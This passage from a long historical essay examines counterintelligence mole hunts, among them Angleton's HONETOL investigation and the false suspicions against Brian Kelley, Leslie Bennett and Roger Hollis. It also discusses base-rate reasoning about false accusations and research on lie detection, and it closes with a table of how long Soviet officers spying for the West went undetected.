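In his first six months with the Americans, Golitsyn pointed to only one spy in the CIA, a man code-named "Sasha" whose surname began with K. He had learned of this case while in the KGB. Angleton then let him read the personnel files of the CIA's Soviet specialists, and Golitsyn began to say there might be as many as six moles in the Soviet division. According to Royden, who had read the CIA's internal reviews, Golitsyn based these later claims on his own analysis of KGB methods. Once he had read the files, his descriptions were no longer independent evidence, because he might have taken any details that fitted a real officer from that officer's file.

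Golitsyn also believed that the KGB was deceiving the West on a vast scale and that even the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China was staged. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who first contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected early in 1964, had never heard of such a plan. Golitsyn took this as proof that the KGB had sent Nosenko. When later defectors vouched for Nosenko, Golitsyn called them plants too. But as Royden points out, a mid-level officer in Nosenko's part of the KGB was unlikely to know about so secret a plan even if it existed, so Nosenko's ignorance was not evidence either way.

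There were better reasons to doubt Nosenko. He exaggerated and got things wrong. He also said the KGB had taken no interest in Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, even though Oswald had lived in the Soviet Union after serving at a radar base used by American spy planes. The CIA's Soviet division locked Nosenko up without charge for about three years and tried to break him. Robarge says the evidence doesn't support the common claim that Angleton ordered this. A review in 1968 failed to show that Nosenko was a false defector, and the CIA then hired him to teach counterintelligence.

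According to *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, the dispute cast doubt on other defectors and led the FBI to question its own sources. Sources inside foreign intelligence services have probably exposed most of the American spies who managed to pass information. The CIA therefore weakened its best means of finding the mole it feared when it treated such sources as likely plants.

### HONETOL

The investigation of CIA officers was code-named HONETOL, apparently a blend of the names of FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and Anatoliy Golitsyn. The best record of it is in extracts from secret histories of Angleton's staff. The CIA (2019) released these extracts, which are also among the Kennedy assassination files. They describe very many suspects but very few actual leads.

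The way investigators chose suspects explains the imbalance. After the war the CIA had hired many people from Eastern Europe because they knew the region and its languages, so a good number of its staff roughly matched the description of Sasha. Investigators then went back through old cases, looking for people who had known or worked with a suspect, and each new name led to others. Many of Angleton's forty were suspected only because they fit a description or had worked with someone who did. The later search for Ames also produced a list of about forty CIA employees, but they were people who had access to the sources the CIA had lost.

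Sasha was a real mole, Igor Orlov, a contract agent in Berlin who had also used the surnames Kopatzky and Koischwitz. The CIA had already dismissed him for incompetence because so many of his cases failed. Angleton could not believe that a former contract agent was the only mole, so he kept hunting for someone more senior.

Published figures vary widely. The CIA's historians count more than forty serving officers under investigation, five of them in particular, while Simpich, in *HONETOL*, says that Angleton's staff looked closely at 14. In 1992 the Deseret News article *20-Year Search for CIA Moles Was Shattering* reported, from David Wise's book *Molehunt*, that the hunt had damaged or destroyed more than 120 careers. That figure is about three times the CIA's count and may include people who lost postings merely because of whom they knew. The CIA's count is safer for the number of officers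 investigated.

Three officers later received compensation:

- **Peter Karlow** had developed gadgets for the wartime service, and his surname began with K. The CIA forced him out in 1963, and he spent 26 years trying to clear his name. Congress eventually awarded him about $500,000.
- **Paul Garbler** had been Orlov's case officer in Berlin and became the CIA's first station chief in Moscow. Wise concluded that the investigators thought Orlov had recruited Garbler rather than the other way round. On his return from Moscow, his superiors sent him to Trinidad.
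- **Richard Kovich** had handled a woman in Norway whom Angleton wrongly took for a Soviet mole. CIA historians rank him among the three officers whom the hunt hurt most.

In 1981 Congress passed an act to compensate Garbler and Kovich, and several years later it passed another for Karlow. CIA staff called these the "Mole Relief Acts".

William Colby, the CIA's director, dismissed Angleton in December 1974. The new counterintelligence chief, George Kalaris, then had a lawyer read the HONETOL files one by one. This took just over a year, and according to the CIA's own history, the lawyer found nothing of merit in any file. The review has two weaknesses. The lawyer recommended destroying file after file, so later researchers can't check his judgement, and Kalaris's deputy, Leonard McCoy, had argued long before then that Nosenko was genuine. But nothing made public in the fifty years since has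 shown that any of the staff officers under investigation was a spy.

Kalaris also found unused counterintelligence leads in a mass of documents that an FBI source had supplied on GRU operations. Angleton's staff had kept these leads from the CIA divisions responsible for the countries where the GRU's agents were working, perhaps for fear of a mole or simply out of habit. Either way, the hunt for an imagined mole in the CIA may have let Soviet agents elsewhere go undetected for longer.

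It is less clear how badly the hunt hurt the CIA's own spying. The historian John Prados told the conference that the agency developed no significant Soviet sources between 1960 and 1975, compared with at least ten in the following decade. That isn't quite right, since Oleg Penkovsky, one of the West's best sources, began working for the CIA and MI6 in 1961. Robarge, citing internal records, said that the Soviet division kept working throughout, that the worst years were roughly 1964 to 1970, and that activity was already recovering before Angleton left. Robarge's account seems closer to the truth, although he conceded that activity had slipped and that suspicion was widespread.

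The mole hunters eventually came under suspicion themselves. Bagley was investigated, although he shared many of Angleton's views. Clare Petty, who worked on Angleton's staff, decided that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent. There has never been good evidence that Angleton was a mole, and even his harshest critics at the conference dismissed the idea.

### The case for Angleton

Angleton's defenders say he was doing his job. Bagley argued that every investigation began with a specific lead and that ignoring one would have been negligent. He also denied that the CIA had turned away any defector because of Angleton. Edward Epstein, a journalist who met Angleton some eighty times, thought Ames had proved Angleton right that the KGB could use a mole's reports on American reactions to adjust false information until the Americans believed it. After Ames's arrest, the CIA found that it had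 passed reports from Soviet sources to presidents even when its own officers suspected that the KGB controlled those sources. Royden accepted that the KGB had used Ames for a few deceptions, but said most CIA professionals saw no sign of a grand deception.

Angleton's defenders also argue that some moles from his time remain unexplained. Bagley said that at least two had come to light since the Cold War, one of them with the KGB code name "Dobble", and that circumstantial evidence pointed to two more. He thought the KGB had sent Nosenko in 1962 to protect such people. More recently, Howard Blum's *The Spy Who Knew Too Much* argued that there were at least two, and a review on Mal Warwick on Books called the argument persuasive. Robarge lists among Angleton's achievements that Sasha is the only Soviet mole known from his years in charge, though he doubts how much credit Angleton deserves.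 These two defences conflict, because if Bagley is right, Angleton's staff missed the real moles while it investigated more than forty other people.

Bagley could be right, because a failed search is weak evidence that there was no mole. But some of his evidence came from former KGB officers, who had little reason to be honest with him, and the CIA has not released most of the case files. Even if an undiscovered mole caused some of the losses, that would justify a search but not giving Golitsyn the personnel files.

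Angleton's defenders have a stronger case when they criticize the history books. Robarge calls Tom Mangold's biography a prosecutor's brief and thinks Wise went beyond the facts in saying that the hunt "shattered" the CIA. Cleveland Cram, who wrote the agency's classified history of Angleton's staff, disliked Angleton's methods, but he also documented bias in Angleton's favor. His *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993), published by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes how Angleton fed his theories to sympathetic writers after his dismissal. Epstein later admitted that Angleton, Bagley and others had given him large amounts of classified information.

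### Did the hunt lengthen Ames's career?

The claim about a chilling effect is that after 1974 the CIA staffed counterintelligence poorly and came to treat suspicion of colleagues as disreputable, and that these changes let Ames spy for longer than he otherwise would have. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's inspector general, foresaw part of this in 1959, when he warned that Angleton's staff would suffer serious damage if it became known for investigating fellow employees. He wanted the Office of Security alone to bear that stigma.

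There is good evidence that the CIA staffed counterintelligence poorly after Angleton. Robarge says that the agency filled Angleton's old staff with officers on short postings, that ambitious people avoided it, and that managers used it for employees they didn't know what to do with. Ames's career partly fits this description. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that in 1982 neither of his immediate supervisors in Mexico City supported him for a deputy chief's job elsewhere in Latin America, mainly because his work was mediocre. The following year, nobody there objected when he moved to Soviet counterintelligence, a far more sensitive post. But he had earned excellent ratings earlier in New York, and a former colleague from that office had asked for him.

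Angleton's own staff had been weak too, so it is hard to blame the reaction to him for the weakness that followed. When Kalaris took over, he and McCoy found that the staff had no Russian speakers and knew very little about the Soviet Union. Prados pointed out that Angleton had complained in the 1950s of counterintelligence's low status and poor training, and that both problems remained in 1975. The new managers then failed to build a good staff.

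There is less evidence that suspicion became disreputable. Bagley recalled colleagues sneering at it as "sick-think". Robarge quoted the CIA's inspector general, who wrote after Ames's arrest that an "Angleton syndrome" was weakening counterintelligence. This is the most direct support in the Ames inquiries, and it comes from investigators who had access to the people and files. It also fits the behaviour of the subordinate in Rome who suspected Ames but told no senior manager.

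Yet people also kept quiet about colleagues in agencies that had not gone through a hunt like Angleton's. The FBI had not purged its own agents, and it was slower to suspect Robert Hanssen than the CIA was to suspect Ames. Suspicion was not taboo at the CIA by the late 1980s, either. The agency set up a task force in 1986, investigated another employee of the Soviet division in 1988, and received a colleague's report about Ames's money in 1989. Some of the caution after 1974 probably had little to do with moles. Colby dismissed Angleton just after the *New York Times* exposed illegal spying on Americans, and congressional investigators then spent more than a year on the agency's abuses.

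Taylor and Snow propose another way Angleton's outlook might have helped Ames. They found that during Angleton's two decades in charge, ideology declined as a motive among American spies and money became more important. Drawing on a reviewer's comment, they suggest that an agency looking for ideological spies like Philby may have found it hard to notice people like Ames, who spied for money. They present this as speculation, and the search for Ames gives it little support. The CIA's suspect in 1988 had attracted attention partly by spending too much, so investigators already knew that a mole might be motivated by money. They didn't follow up the same sign in Ames because they lacked time and staff.

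Prompt use of access lists and bank records might have led to Ames's arrest in about September 1989, nearly four and a half years before the FBI caught him. That gap is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by the chilling effect of Angleton's mole hunt. Other causes explain much of it, including the months the CIA spent suspecting a breach of communications at the Moscow embassy, the false leads it followed and its rivalry with the FBI.

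The inspector general estimated that understaffing delayed the Ames investigation by two years or more, while one overworked investigator was responsible for examining his finances. Of the delays, this one best fits the chilling effect, because an agency that valued counterintelligence would probably have assigned more people. But how much of the staff shortage was due to Angleton is a matter of opinion.

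## Wrongly accused officers and the reluctance to suspect colleagues

James Angleton's staff suspected many CIA officers merely because they fitted a vague description. The FBI had a better starting point when it began looking for another mole after Aldrich Ames's arrest in 1994. It knew which secret cases the Russians had learned about and could ask who else had known of them. It still spent years investigating an innocent man without suspecting its own employee, Robert Hanssen.

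### Brian Kelley

Brian Kelley was a CIA counterintelligence officer who had worked out how Moscow communicated with its "illegals", spies who live abroad without diplomatic cover. According to The Washington Times (2011), his discovery led to Felix Bloch, an American diplomat whom investigators photographed in Vienna exchanging a briefcase with one of these spies. The case collapsed after Hanssen warned the Russians, but the FBI suspected Kelley of the leak. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley recalls that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the inquiry and that investigators ruled out everyone except him.

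Today I Found Out's *Spy Hunt* describes a matrix that the FBI used to compare about 100 suspects with the known clues, cutting the list to seven and then to Kelley. In its 2003 review, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls the initial choice of suspect understandable, but finds that agents became too sure of it, partly because they thought an objective and scientific process had produced the name. The FBI was looking at CIA employees, and the mole was not one of them, so any name left at the end was bound to be wrong.

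The FBI then tested Kelley twice without telling him he was a suspect. It gave him a polygraph test on the pretext that he was joining a new investigation, and he passed. Later an agent posing as a Russian officer came to his door and offered to get him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning. His lawyer, John Moustakas, says the mole hunters took both results as proof that Kelley was a brilliant spy. Moustakas is not neutral, but the inspector general also found that the squad had lost some objectivity. Eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley was telling the truth.

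Some of the FBI's clues were accurate. In February 1999 agents asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether Kelley talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs. Both details fitted Hanssen, who had taken diamonds from the KGB and spent some of its money in strip clubs. Agents misread other clues. When they secretly searched Kelley's house, they found a hand-drawn map of a nearby park where they had seen Russian officers, and took the marks on it for places where he left documents. The marks showed his jogging routes, and Hanssen lived even closer to the park than Kelley did.

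The investigation of Kelley lasted four years, according to CBS News. The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011* reports that the FBI confronted him in August 1999 and the CIA then suspended him for 21 months. Investigators also told his daughter, who had followed him into the CIA, that he was a spy. Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer who writes for ClearanceJobs, says the FBI wrongly suspected him and other colleagues too, and that they lost their posts or went on leave before it cleared them. When the team listened to a KGB recording of the mole and heard that the voice wasn't Kelley's, the hard-liners argued that he must have used an intermediary, before someone recognised Hanssen's voice.

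Hanssen was not spying when the FBI settled on Kelley, and he didn't resume until July 1999. If agents had found him in about 1997, nearly four years sooner than they did, they would have prevented his last 19 months of spying, when he betrayed two FBI sources in Russian intelligence. They had some reason to look inside the bureau. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent arrested for spying in 1996, had told his questioners that they might want to consider Hanssen. In early 1999, Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent who had studied Pitts's case, urged the FBI to search its own ranks. He recalls hearing that the FBI was "99.9 percent sure" it had no spy.

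### Leslie James Bennett and Gilles Brunet

Canadian investigators correctly suspected that they had a mole, but they too chose the wrong man. Leslie James Bennett, a Welsh civilian, ran Soviet counterintelligence for the Security Service of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), then Canada's equivalent of MI5. The service's analysts had good reason to fear a leak because so many of its operations had failed without explanation. The Center for the Study of Intelligence traces the suspicion of Bennett to loose speculation by Clare Petty of Angleton's staff. Angleton advised the Canadians to consult Anatoliy Golitsyn, the defector who had encouraged Angleton's own mole hunt. Golitsyn, who had stayed at Bennett's home only a year earlier, declared him a KGB mole.

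Investigators connected Bennett to the failures mainly because he had access to everything, and they even held his long hours against him. McIntosh (2004), in *Falsely accused as KGB mole, RCMP spy dies in Australia*, describes a two-year investigation that peaked in the spring of 1972, when a team of five questioned Bennett for five days in an Ottawa hotel. Bennett passed his polygraph tests, and nobody found substantial evidence against him. The RCMP discharged him on medical grounds anyway. His marriage collapsed, and he eventually settled in Australia.

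The real mole was almost certainly Gilles Brunet, an RCMP sergeant whose father had once led the security branch. CKPGToday's *Inside the CSIS probe that identified a Canadian mole who spied* (2021) describes the evidence in files from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which replaced the RCMP's Security Service in 1984. No Soviet case that Brunet knew about succeeded, although other parts of the country had successes in the same years. In each case that investigators could document, the operation failed as soon as he learned of it. They also heard that somebody had found $960 in crisp $20 bills in his car in 1968, when he was in debt and earning less than $10,000 a year.

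Bennett knew about every operation, so he also knew about every one that failed and was bound to look like a suspect. Asking which operations had succeeded even though he knew about them would have been a fairer test, and would have given much better evidence than his access alone.

Brunet worked for the KGB from the late 1960s. He lost his direct access in 1973, when the RCMP dismissed him for refusing to drop a friend with alleged underworld connections. If the force had suspected him instead of Bennett in about 1970, it might have ended that access three years earlier. CSIS concluded that he went on helping the KGB through his former colleagues. An inquiry into leaks made him a prime suspect in 1978, but the full investigation began only after a tip in August 1982, probably from a Soviet defector. The mistake about Bennett contributed to about 12 more years undetected, though Brunet was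 no longer inside the service for most of them. He died of an apparent heart attack in April 1984, while the RCMP was closing in on him.

Brunet's dismissal in 1973 may have made the mistake about Bennett harder to see. If fewer operations failed afterward, it would have looked as if removing Bennett in 1972 had worked.

In 1987 CSIS told the government it was satisfied that Brunet had been the KGB's agent. The government did not publicly clear Bennett until 1993, after a television programme exposed the case. He received $100,000 in compensation according to McIntosh, or $140,000 according to the Center for the Study of Intelligence. He never got the full apology he wanted.

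### Roger Hollis, Graham Mitchell and Operation Wedlock

Hanssen and Brunet were real moles, although investigators first blamed other people. When MI5 investigated its own chiefs, it may have been looking for a mole who didn't exist.

Golitsyn spent nearly five months in Britain in 1963 and strongly impressed Arthur Martin, the MI5 officer who would take Anthony Blunt's confession the following year. Martin also thought that somebody had warned Kim Philby before MI6 confronted him in Beirut that January. The few people who had known of the plan included Roger Hollis, MI5's director general, and his deputy, Graham Mitchell. Hollis authorised a secret investigation of Mitchell, who retired the same year. It produced no proof, and the mole hunters turned to Hollis himself, who retired in 1965. Peter Wright, a scientist who had become MI5's most determined mole hunter, never gave up the case.

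Hollis's accusers relied on failed operations and on defectors' descriptions of a Soviet source in British counterintelligence. As with Bennett, they could link almost any failure to a man at the top. Michael Goleniewski, the Polish officer who had exposed George Blake, pointed to MI5's successes when a journalist asked him about Hollis in the early 1980s. He listed the Soviet agents MI5 had caught with his information and said that a mole at the head of MI5 would have helped them all escape. This is a better argument than a list of failures, but it isn't conclusive, since the KGB sacrificed other agents to help Heinz Felfe.

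In the 1970s Burke Trend, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the case against Hollis for more than a year and found it not proven, according to The New York Review of Books. Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in 1981 that reviews had found no evidence to support the charges. Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorised history, also rejects the case.

Hollis had died in 1973, so he could not answer the accusation in public. The wider search led several MI6 officers to resign under pressure, for reasons nobody has explained. Many younger people in MI5 thought Wright had disrupted the service more than the Russians had.

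In June 2025, the *Guardian* revealed an even longer British inquiry, Operation Wedlock. It began when the CIA warned that a senior MI6 officer might be working for Moscow. MI5 followed the lead for up to 20 years and gave up in 2015 without a conclusion. According to ClearanceJobs, MI5 used dozens of officers across Europe and the Middle East and set up a fake security company opposite MI6's headquarters, although no intercepted messages or suspicious payments supported the tip.

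Outsiders don't know who the officer was, so they can't judge whether he was guilty, how much the inquiry harmed him, or whether it helped a different mole stay hidden longer. Burgess, who was falsely suspected himself, still calls the operation prudent. That is a reasonable view of the decision to begin, since the CIA had supplied the leads that exposed Blake and Felfe. Continuing for two decades is harder to defend if the evidence never improved.

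### Why innocent suspects outnumber moles

Suppose an agency has 20,000 employees, two of whom are moles, and a test that catches 90% of moles and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, the test will flag 1.8 moles and about 200 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags will be moles.

No known test for spies is that accurate, but the number of moles is realistic. In 1988 the FBI had a little over 20,000 employees, and two of them, Hanssen and Pitts, were working for Moscow. Moles are rarer in the government as a whole. On Herbig's list, 37 people had begun spying and were still free at the start of 1985, when about four million Americans held security clearances.

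Further tests of the same quality improve the odds quickly, as long as their errors are independent.

| | Moles remaining | Innocent people remaining | Chance that a suspect is a mole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any test | 2 | 19,998 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After failing one test | 1.8 | 200 | 1 in 112 |
| After failing two | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |
| After failing three | 1.5 | 0.02 | 99% |

The clues in a mole hunt are seldom independent. An innocent person who fits one is usually more likely than other innocent people to fit the next. Kelley's job explained both why he knew about many of the lost cases and why he had studied Soviet illegals, so counting these as separate clues made him look much guiltier than he should have.

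Passing should also count as evidence of innocence. A pass on the imaginary test cuts the odds that someone is a mole to about a tenth. If investigators treat a pass as a sign of exceptional cunning, no result can help the suspect, so there is no point in giving the test.

The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, made a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than most of the evidence supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. If they set it to fail fewer people, only 39 innocent people would fail, but eight of the spies would pass.

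After Ames's arrest, officials in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests. The bureau's most senior managers refused, largely because they feared false positives. The fear was justified, but a false positive does far less harm if it leads to a discreet look at someone's bank records than if it leads to suspension.

David Szady, who ran the search that targeted Kelley, made a related argument in his own defence. He said the FBI couldn't analyse every employee's finances, and that breaking into a computer or spending $75,000 on a house didn't make Hanssen a spy. He was right about each clue alone, but the FBI never combined Hanssen's hacking, his money, his access to the lost cases and Pitts's remark, which were much more informative together because they came from different sources.

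### What colleagues report

Because moles are rare, colleagues also have a respectable reason to keep quiet. If a workmate is drinking heavily or has more money than before, the cause is probably a bad marriage or an inheritance. Reporting it may damage an innocent person's career and is very unlikely to catch a spy.

Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies interviewed officials at federal agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and other employees for *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), a study for the Pentagon's research centre PERSEREC. The rules required people to report a wide range of worrying behaviour, but very few reports came in. Participants were willing to report acts with an obvious connection to security, such as giving classified documents to a foreigner, but were reluctant to report personal problems such as heavy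 drinking, partly because they couldn't see how these threatened national security.

What people say in a focus group is a poor guide to what they would do. *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange, describes an experiment at a Dutch university. An experimenter asked 149 students to help recruit friends for a plainly harmful study, and gave them a chance to report him to an ethics committee. Only 9% reported him, and 77% did as he asked. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 students, 65% said they would have reported him. The students were deciding whether to report a stranger in authority, so the percentages don't carry over to friends in an office, but the gap suggests that surveys overstate how many people would speak up.

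The FBI's experience with Hanssen fits this pattern. While he supervised a squad in New York, his subordinates could see that he mishandled classified information, but his superiors never heard about it. A later supervisor at headquarters thought him the strangest person he had ever worked with in the FBI but gave him very favourable evaluations.

Still, silence is only part of the reason moles go undetected for so long. People had reported Ames, Ana Montes and Hanssen years before their arrests. The employees who stay silent because they expect nothing to come of a report may have learned this from experience.

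### Lies and rare targets in the laboratory

A colleague who asks a mole a direct question is unlikely to be able to tell whether the answer is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 participants. In a typical study, people watched or listened to strangers, about half of whom were lying, and judged who was telling the truth. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Professionals such as police officers did no better than students.

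If interviewers with those success rates asked all 20,000 employees in the imaginary agency whether they were spies, they would on average disbelieve roughly one of the two moles and 7,800 innocent people.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the bias towards belief with truth-default theory. He argues that people normally don't consider whether they are hearing a lie until something makes them suspicious, such as a motive to lie or a fact that doesn't fit. Believing by default serves them well because most statements are true, but it leaves them open to the occasional good liar. The psychologist Chris Street disputes part of this. He thinks people believe others because honesty is the best guess when they have little information, and that they adjust the guess to the circumstances. On either account, a colleague who sees nothing unusual will believe a mole.

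Levine also found that people rarely catch lies from the liar's manner alone. In a 2002 study led by Hee Sun Park, he and several colleagues asked 202 students how they had discovered a lie. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. The students were remembering lies they had eventually caught, so the study leaves out undetected lies, just as a list of arrested spies leaves out those who were never caught. Even so, the result resembles the history of moles. Defectors, files and bank records have exposed them far more often than nervous behavior has.

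Skilled questioning can do better than watching. In a 2014 study by Levine and colleagues, trained interviewers questioned people who had been given a chance to cheat in a trivia game. One interviewer judged all 33 of his subjects correctly, and five others judged 98% of another 89 correctly. These interviewers knew exactly what the offence was and when it could have happened, and the cheaters were amateurs with little to lose. Scott Carmichael, who interviewed Montes in 1996, didn't know whether she had committed an offence or what it might be.

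People also look less hard for things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people who had pressed "no" hundreds of times pressed it again too quickly. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. But Wolfe's group found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed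 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a test where half showed cancer.

Wolfe and his colleagues also found that rarity mainly made people less willing to say "yes", so they missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. People in an intelligence agency may similarly explain warnings away when hardly anyone expects a mole, then see signs of guilt in a jogging map once the agency is sure it has one. This is only an analogy, because a radiologist looks at an image for a few minutes and a tumour, unlike a mole, isn't deliberately disguised. Moles are also much rarer than the targets in any of these experiments, and colleagues almost never find out whether they were right to trust someone.

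### Weighing the two errors

A missed mole can get people killed, as when Hanssen contributed to the execution of at least three sources. A false accusation can ruin a career, a marriage and a person's health, and it may also make colleagues less willing to report anything. To some extent an agency has to choose between these errors, because if it suspects more people, it will generally catch more moles but also harm more innocent people.

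In the Kelley and Bennett cases, the agencies accused an innocent man and also missed the real mole, because investigators who were sure of their suspect stopped looking for anyone else. Better procedures could have reduced both errors. Several of the 21 recommendations that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General made to the FBI address this problem. They include a permanent unit to investigate whether the FBI itself had a mole, a senior post in the bureau's counterespionage section for officials from the CIA and other agencies, and rules for removing possible suspects from an investigation.

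It also called for supervisors and prosecutors to test the case against a suspect. The FBI had sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that left out important weaknesses in the evidence and expressed no doubt that the CIA suspect was a mole, although several senior managers had serious doubts. As a simple additional safeguard, investigators could write down before each test which result would count in the suspect's favour.

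Other recommendations would apply mild checks to many people instead of harsh ones to a few. The inspector general proposed annual financial disclosure for everyone with access to sensitive information, and Hanssen said this would have deterred him more than any other measure. It also proposed a central office to collect troubling reports about employees. Such an office could notice that three minor reports concerned the same person, and a colleague could pass on a worry without having to decide whether it pointed to espionage. Wood and Marshall-Mies suggested making that decision easier by giving staff a short list of specific acts they must report.

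Little direct evidence shows how well these procedures work, since an agency can't count the moles it still misses. A central file of unproven allegations is also dangerous, as Angleton's files on CIA officers were. The file is safer if its keepers record evidence that clears people as carefully as evidence that incriminates them, and if unsupported allegations eventually expire.

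## Western sources inside Soviet intelligence: how long they survived

The publicly named Soviet officers who secretly worked for the West lasted at least as long as the Americans who worked for Moscow. If harsh security shortens a mole's career, they should have lasted less time, because the KGB worried less about harming innocent employees. It could recall an officer from abroad on a pretext, question him without charge and have him shot.

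### Eleven officers and an engineer

The table covers 11 of the best-known Soviet and Russian intelligence officers who worked for the West. One of them served in the SVR, which took over the KGB's foreign work in 1991. Adolf Tolkachev appears last because he was an engineer at a military research institute and did not belong to an intelligence service. The times are detection latencies, like those given for the Americans.

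| Source | Service | Began | End | Time undetected | Fate | What exposed him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyotr Popov | GRU | January 1953 | Arrest, February 1959 | 6 years | Execution, 1960 | Disputed |
| Oleg Penkovsky | GRU | August 1960 | Seizure, September 1962 | 2 years | Execution, 1963 | KGB surveillance |
| Dmitri Polyakov | GRU | 1961 | Arrest, 1986 | About 25 years | Execution, 1988 | Hanssen and Ames |
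| Aleksei Kulak | KGB | 1962 | Death, about 1984 | About 22 years | Natural death | Never caught |
| Oleg Gordievsky | KGB | 1974 | Recall, May 1985 | About 10½ years | Escape to Britain | Disputed, possibly Ames |
| Boris Yuzhin | KGB | About 1978 | Arrest, December 1986 | About 8 years | Prison until 1992 | Ames and Hanssen |
| Vladimir Vetrov | KGB | Early 1981 | 1983, while in prison | About 2 years | Execution, 1985 | A murder, then his spying came out |
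| Valery Martynov | KGB | April 1982 | Arrest, November 1985 | 3 years 7 months | Execution, 1987 | Ames and Hanssen |
| Sergei Motorin | KGB | January 1983 | Arrest, late 1985 | Almost 3 years | Execution, 1987 | Ames and Hanssen |
| Sergei Skripal | GRU | About 1995 | Arrest, December 2004 | About 9½ years | Prison, then exchange in 2010 | Disputed |
| Aleksandr Poteyev | SVR | About 2000 | Flight, June 2010 | About 10 years | Escape to America | His own flight |
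| Adolf Tolkachev | None (engineer) | January 1977 | Arrest, first half of 1985 | About 8 years | Execution, 1986 | Howard, then Ames |

The 11 officers lasted between two years and about 25, with a median of about eight. The middle case is Yuzhin, whose start date is one of the least certain. The FBI recruited him sometime between his arrival in San Francisco in 1975 and his departure in 1982, so the median could be anywhere from six years to nine and a half. The start dates for Skripal and Poteyev are also approximate. Moscow courts convicted both men, Poteyev in his absence, but kept most of the evidence secret.

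The median for Herbig's list of Americans is two years, or about three and a half for those who passed something. Even the second figure is a poor comparison, because the list includes many sergeants, clerks and engineers. A closer comparison is the five Americans from the CIA and FBI who worked for Moscow in the 1980s and 1990s (Howard, Nicholson, Ames, Pitts and Hanssen). Their median is eight years and ten months, which is not meaningfully different from eight years in groups this small.

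### Who found them

Penkovsky's case is the clearest success for Soviet counterintelligence. *The True Story Behind the Movie "The Courier"* (Burkett, 2022) describes how KGB officers photographed Greville Wynne, the British businessman who carried Penkovsky's material, entering the flat of MI6's Moscow chief in 1961. The GRU gave the KGB the cover story, that Wynne was Penkovsky's source, and the KGB let Penkovsky travel to Paris that September. In July 1962 it bugged a hotel room where Wynne and Penkovsky met, and searched the room that night. In September it poisoned Penkovsky, took him to hospital and searched his flat while he was there.

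Even in this success, the KGB had help from a Western traitor, George Blake, who had told it years earlier who the MI6 chief was. Tennent Bagley, the former CIA officer who defended Angleton's mole hunt, argued that a mole had exposed Penkovsky within two weeks of his first meeting with Western officers in April 1961, and that the KGB let him carry on for 16 months to protect the mole. Bagley relied on a KGB recording of Penkovsky and Wynne from that time. But the KGB watched every visiting Westerner, so the tape shows only that it was listening to Wynne. If Bagley were right, the KGB would also have had to let Penkovsky give away thousands of pages of military secrets during those 16 months.

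Popov's case is harder to classify. The CIA's declassified history *Popov* describes a likeable but careless man who forgot where his meetings were. He once took the wrong train through West Berlin without permission, and a Soviet soldier reported him, but his superior only reprimanded him. In the autumn of 1958, a drunken GRU officer made a scene at the door of a woman in Vienna whom Popov had once employed as an agent. An inquiry then found that Popov was still in touch with her. Moscow recalled him in November, and the GRU dismissed him.

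Wilson Center's *A New Twist in the Old Case* uses the personnel file of Valentin Zvezdenkov, a KGB counterintelligence officer, to argue that the KGB identified Popov before it intercepted the letter usually blamed for his exposure. In September 1957 Zvezdenkov took over the KGB department in East Germany that supported illegals, while Popov did the same work for the GRU there. Zvezdenkov left that post five days before Moscow recalled Popov. In the usual account, a CIA officer posted a letter to Popov by mistake in January 1959, and the KGB retrieved it from the mailbox. Gateway to Russia's *How a Soviet military intelligence officer became the first CIA double agent* gives a Russian version of this story. The letter may have supplied proof, but it came too late to explain the recall.

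The timing is suggestive, but a staff transfer isn't proof, and the GRU left Popov on night duty with access to his unit's files that same week. Blake also had a part in this case, having given the KGB a Western report, for which Popov was the source, of a speech by Marshal Zhukov. The CIA thinks the KGB later questioned Popov about Zhukov to make sure it had caught the right man.

The CIA knows the date of Popov's arrest because he secretly passed a note to his American contact in Moscow. After arresting him, the KGB made him keep meeting the contact while wearing a microphone. That September he handed over the note, rolled to the size of a cigarette, in which he wrote that he had been a prisoner since February. CIA officers at first thought it was a hoax. Without the note, Western records might date his arrest several months too late.

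Vetrov, who worked for French intelligence, gave himself away. In February 1982 he stabbed his mistress and killed a man who approached them, and he went to prison for murder. The KGB did not learn until the following year that he was also a spy.

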